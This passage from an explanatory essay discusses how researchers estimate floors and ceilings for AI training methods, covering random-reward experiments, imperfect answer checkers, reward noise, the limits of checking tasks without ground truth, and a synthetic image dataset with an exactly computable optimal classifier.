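| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both versions, so it can't explain the difference between them. Mao and colleagues conclude that the effect of random rewards depends on the starting model and on the information in its prompts. They argue that a model can have abilities it doesn't yet fully use, and that some runs with random rewards happen to strengthen those abilities.

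The runs behind these averages varied widely. One of the 16 runs behind the 4.5-point average took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run contributed about 4.2 points of the average, and the other 15 gained less than half a point each. A single run with random rewards could therefore give almost any floor. Reporting the best run would also be misleading, because identifying it requires the true answers, which random rewards were meant to exclude.

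Researchers also have to keep the rest of the training set-up the same, because a floor includes everything that the other parts contribute. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, the score never went above 23%. The random rewards were equally uninformative, but the instruction still specified what kind of task to practise.

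The "correct" rewards at the other end may not be perfect either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the programs and models that score answers in this kind of training. Programs that check mathematics often reject right answers because of how the answers are formatted, and in one of the studies, fixing these errors raised the final score from 51.8% to 54.5%. A ceiling measured with an ordinary checker can therefore be somewhat too low.

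Random errors may do little harm, though. When one team reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Either the method tolerates noise or the model would have improved anyway. Telling which requires a run with 50% of the rewards reversed, where they carry no information. Gupta and Joshi report that this model learned nothing at 50%, which supports the first explanation.

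### Tasks where nobody knows the answer

All these checks require ground truth. Huang and colleagues could remove the labels and see what changed only because school mathematics problems come with an answer key. Nobody can build the oracle component for work that people can't judge reliably, so researchers have to use easier tasks with known answers, or artificial data for which they can calculate the best possible score.

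Easier tasks let researchers study real models doing real work. Burns and colleagues used a weak model in place of human supervisors for this reason, and the debate experiments hid a story from the judge. Such experiments don't prove that the same part will cause the failure when the task gets harder. Gupta and Joshi describe a checking model, used without reference answers, that wrongly rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter. On the easy problems, perfect judgements would have rescued almost no right answers, so a researcher who tested only those might have decided that the checker was good enough. The same checker caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

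Researchers can repeat an ideal-part test at several levels of difficulty and see whether the gap between baseline and ceiling widens. That would have revealed the trend in the checker's mistakes. But extrapolating the trend to harder problems assumes that it continues past the last level at which people know the answers, and no test at or below that level can establish that it will.

Artificial data avoids the need for human labels. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, trained a separate image generator on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. They chose a kind of generator, called a normalizing flow, that can state exactly how probable any image is. They then produced new images and used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each was to belong to each class:

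P(class | image) = p(image | class) P(class) / p(image)

The best possible classifier always picks the most probable class. Its average accuracy over all the images is 99.77%, and no classifier can avoid the remaining 0.23% of mistakes because the images are ambiguous. The formula for an ideal debate judge uses the same calculation. Five real classifiers trained on 50,000 of these images scored between 97.0% and 98.0%, which is 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points below the limit.

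In this artificial world, 99.77% is a true upper bound, unlike a score obtained by running a method with an ideal part, so no change to the training or the labels could beat it. Khorasani and colleagues could also separate the error that more learning would remove from the error that would always remain, whereas an ordinary test measures only the total. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, the removable error fell from 0.160 to 0.026 nats for one classifier, but only from 0.131 to 0.117 for another.

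Even here, correct labels were not the best training data. Classifiers trained on the exact class probabilities beat those trained on a single label per image at four of five training-set sizes, by up to about one point. The label "cat" gives less information than a 70% probability of a cat, much as a forced choice between two robot clips gives less information than a tie.

Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their results matter only as far as the artificial images resemble real ones. They also suggest that the patterns come from the classifiers and the measures rather than the data. But the exact numbers do seem to depend on the data. One classifier's removable error shrank with more data at a rate of 0.030 on the animal images but 0.003 on images imitating a larger collection.

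A limit of this kind also shows how far a whole system falls short without showing which part is responsible, and it ignores how much effort thinking takes. Mao and colleagues point out that the question in a mathematics problem determines the answer, so the best possible score is 100% however hard the problem is. Knowing this doesn't help anyone estimate how well a judge with a few hours could check a proof that no mathematician has managed to follow.
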